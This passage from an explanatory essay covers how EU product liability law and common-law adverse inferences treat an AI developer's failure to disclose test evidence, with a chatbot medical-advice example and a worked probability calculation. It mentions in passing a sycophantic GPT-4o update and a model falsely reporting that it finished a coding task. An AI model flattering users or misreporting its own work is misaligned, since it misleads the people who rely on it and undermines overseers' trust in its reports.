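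### When a court presumes a defect

Silence has stronger consequences under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain harm from defective products, regardless of fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

Evidence passes between the parties in steps:

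1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and protects trade secrets.
3. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.
4. The defendant may rebut the presumption by proving that the product was not defective.

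The claimant still has to prove the damage and, normally, that the defect caused it. But the court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January 2027, and a user falls ill after following its advice on a medicine. The user shows the court the conversation and medical records. The court orders the company to hand over its tests of medical advice, and when the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The company could still commission an independent test of the version the user consulted to try to show that the advice was as safe as people were entitled to expect. A test of a later version would be much less persuasive.

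The presumption depends on evidence that the defendant has. The directive's recitals extend disclosure to new documents that compile or classify existing evidence, but not to new experiments. If the company never tested the system's medical advice, it has no result to withhold. The claimant may then use another rule. Under it, the court presumes a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, for instance because of technical complexity. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

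This could encourage companies to skip tests, as in Matthews and Postlewaite's model of sellers who must publish what they find. But a company that skips an available test also weakens its ability to escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts judge this defence by the knowledge that was available, not by what the manufacturer knew. Under the new directive, a company in OpenAI's position with the sycophantic GPT-4o update could hardly argue that nobody knew how to look for the problem, though it might argue that the existing test was too narrow. Some countries may restrict or exclude this defence.

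Many AI failures will never lead to such a claim. Only individuals can sue, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used professionally. A company that loses money because a model falsely reported finishing a coding task has to rely on its contract. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have allowed courts to presume that a defendant had broken its duty of care if it disobeyed an order to disclose evidence.

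A model already on the market by 9 December 2026 stays under the old directive, which contains no such presumption. But if its manufacturer later changes it substantially through an update, the changed version counts as a new product from the date of that update. A claimant may therefore need the model's update history to know which law applies.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, a claimant there cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, although the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The presumption may therefore become available on different dates in different countries, so an assessor has to check the relevant national law.

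### Silence as a rule about burdens

Courts held silence against parties long before they dealt with software. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith for valuation. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty setting. When the goldsmith did not produce the jewel in court, the judge told the jury to assume it was of the finest quality and set the damages accordingly. The judge did not know how good the stones were, and the assumption put the risk of error on the goldsmith, who could have settled the question by producing them.

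When a court holds a party's silence against it, the court is drawing an adverse inference. This generally requires that the silent party had the evidence, or had a duty to keep or produce it. In the English case *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a court may draw an inference from a witness's absence only if the other side has already presented some evidence on the point, so a claimant cannot rely on silence alone. The court may not draw the inference if there is a satisfactory reason for the absence.

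Unlike the European presumption, the American federal rule on lost electronic records depends on intent. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may presume that the lost information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. The party must also have had a duty to keep the records, which usually begins when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a developer routinely deletes test logs after 90 days and nobody has threatened to sue, the judge cannot infer anything from the deletion. If a complaint arrives and the developer then deletes the logs to hide them, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable.

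None of these rules measures how likely a product is to be defective. Suppose courts order disclosure in 100 cases, 40 of which involve defective products, and 15 defendants fail to disclose. Nine of them are hiding a defect, while the other six have sound products but lost their records or refused to reveal a trade secret. The chance of a defect is therefore 60% among the defendants who fail to disclose, compared with 40% overall. A European court would still presume a defect in all 15 cases, and the six companies with sound products would lose on that point unless they could prove otherwise.

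The presumption is meant to make companies produce their evidence, which gives legislators a reason to accept those six errors. Without it, a company with damaging test results does best to withhold them and let the claimant's case fail for lack of proof. The presumption makes withholding much less useful to the company, and it could work well for its purpose even if many of the companies that stay silent have safe products.

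The burden of proof can also favour the developer. If a claimant cannot prove a defect and no presumption applies, the developer wins, even if nobody tested the property. Someone who compiles a reference class from court records should therefore read the reasons for each judgment. A developer may have lost because it withheld documents or won because the claimant lacked evidence, and neither outcome shows whether the system would have passed a test.
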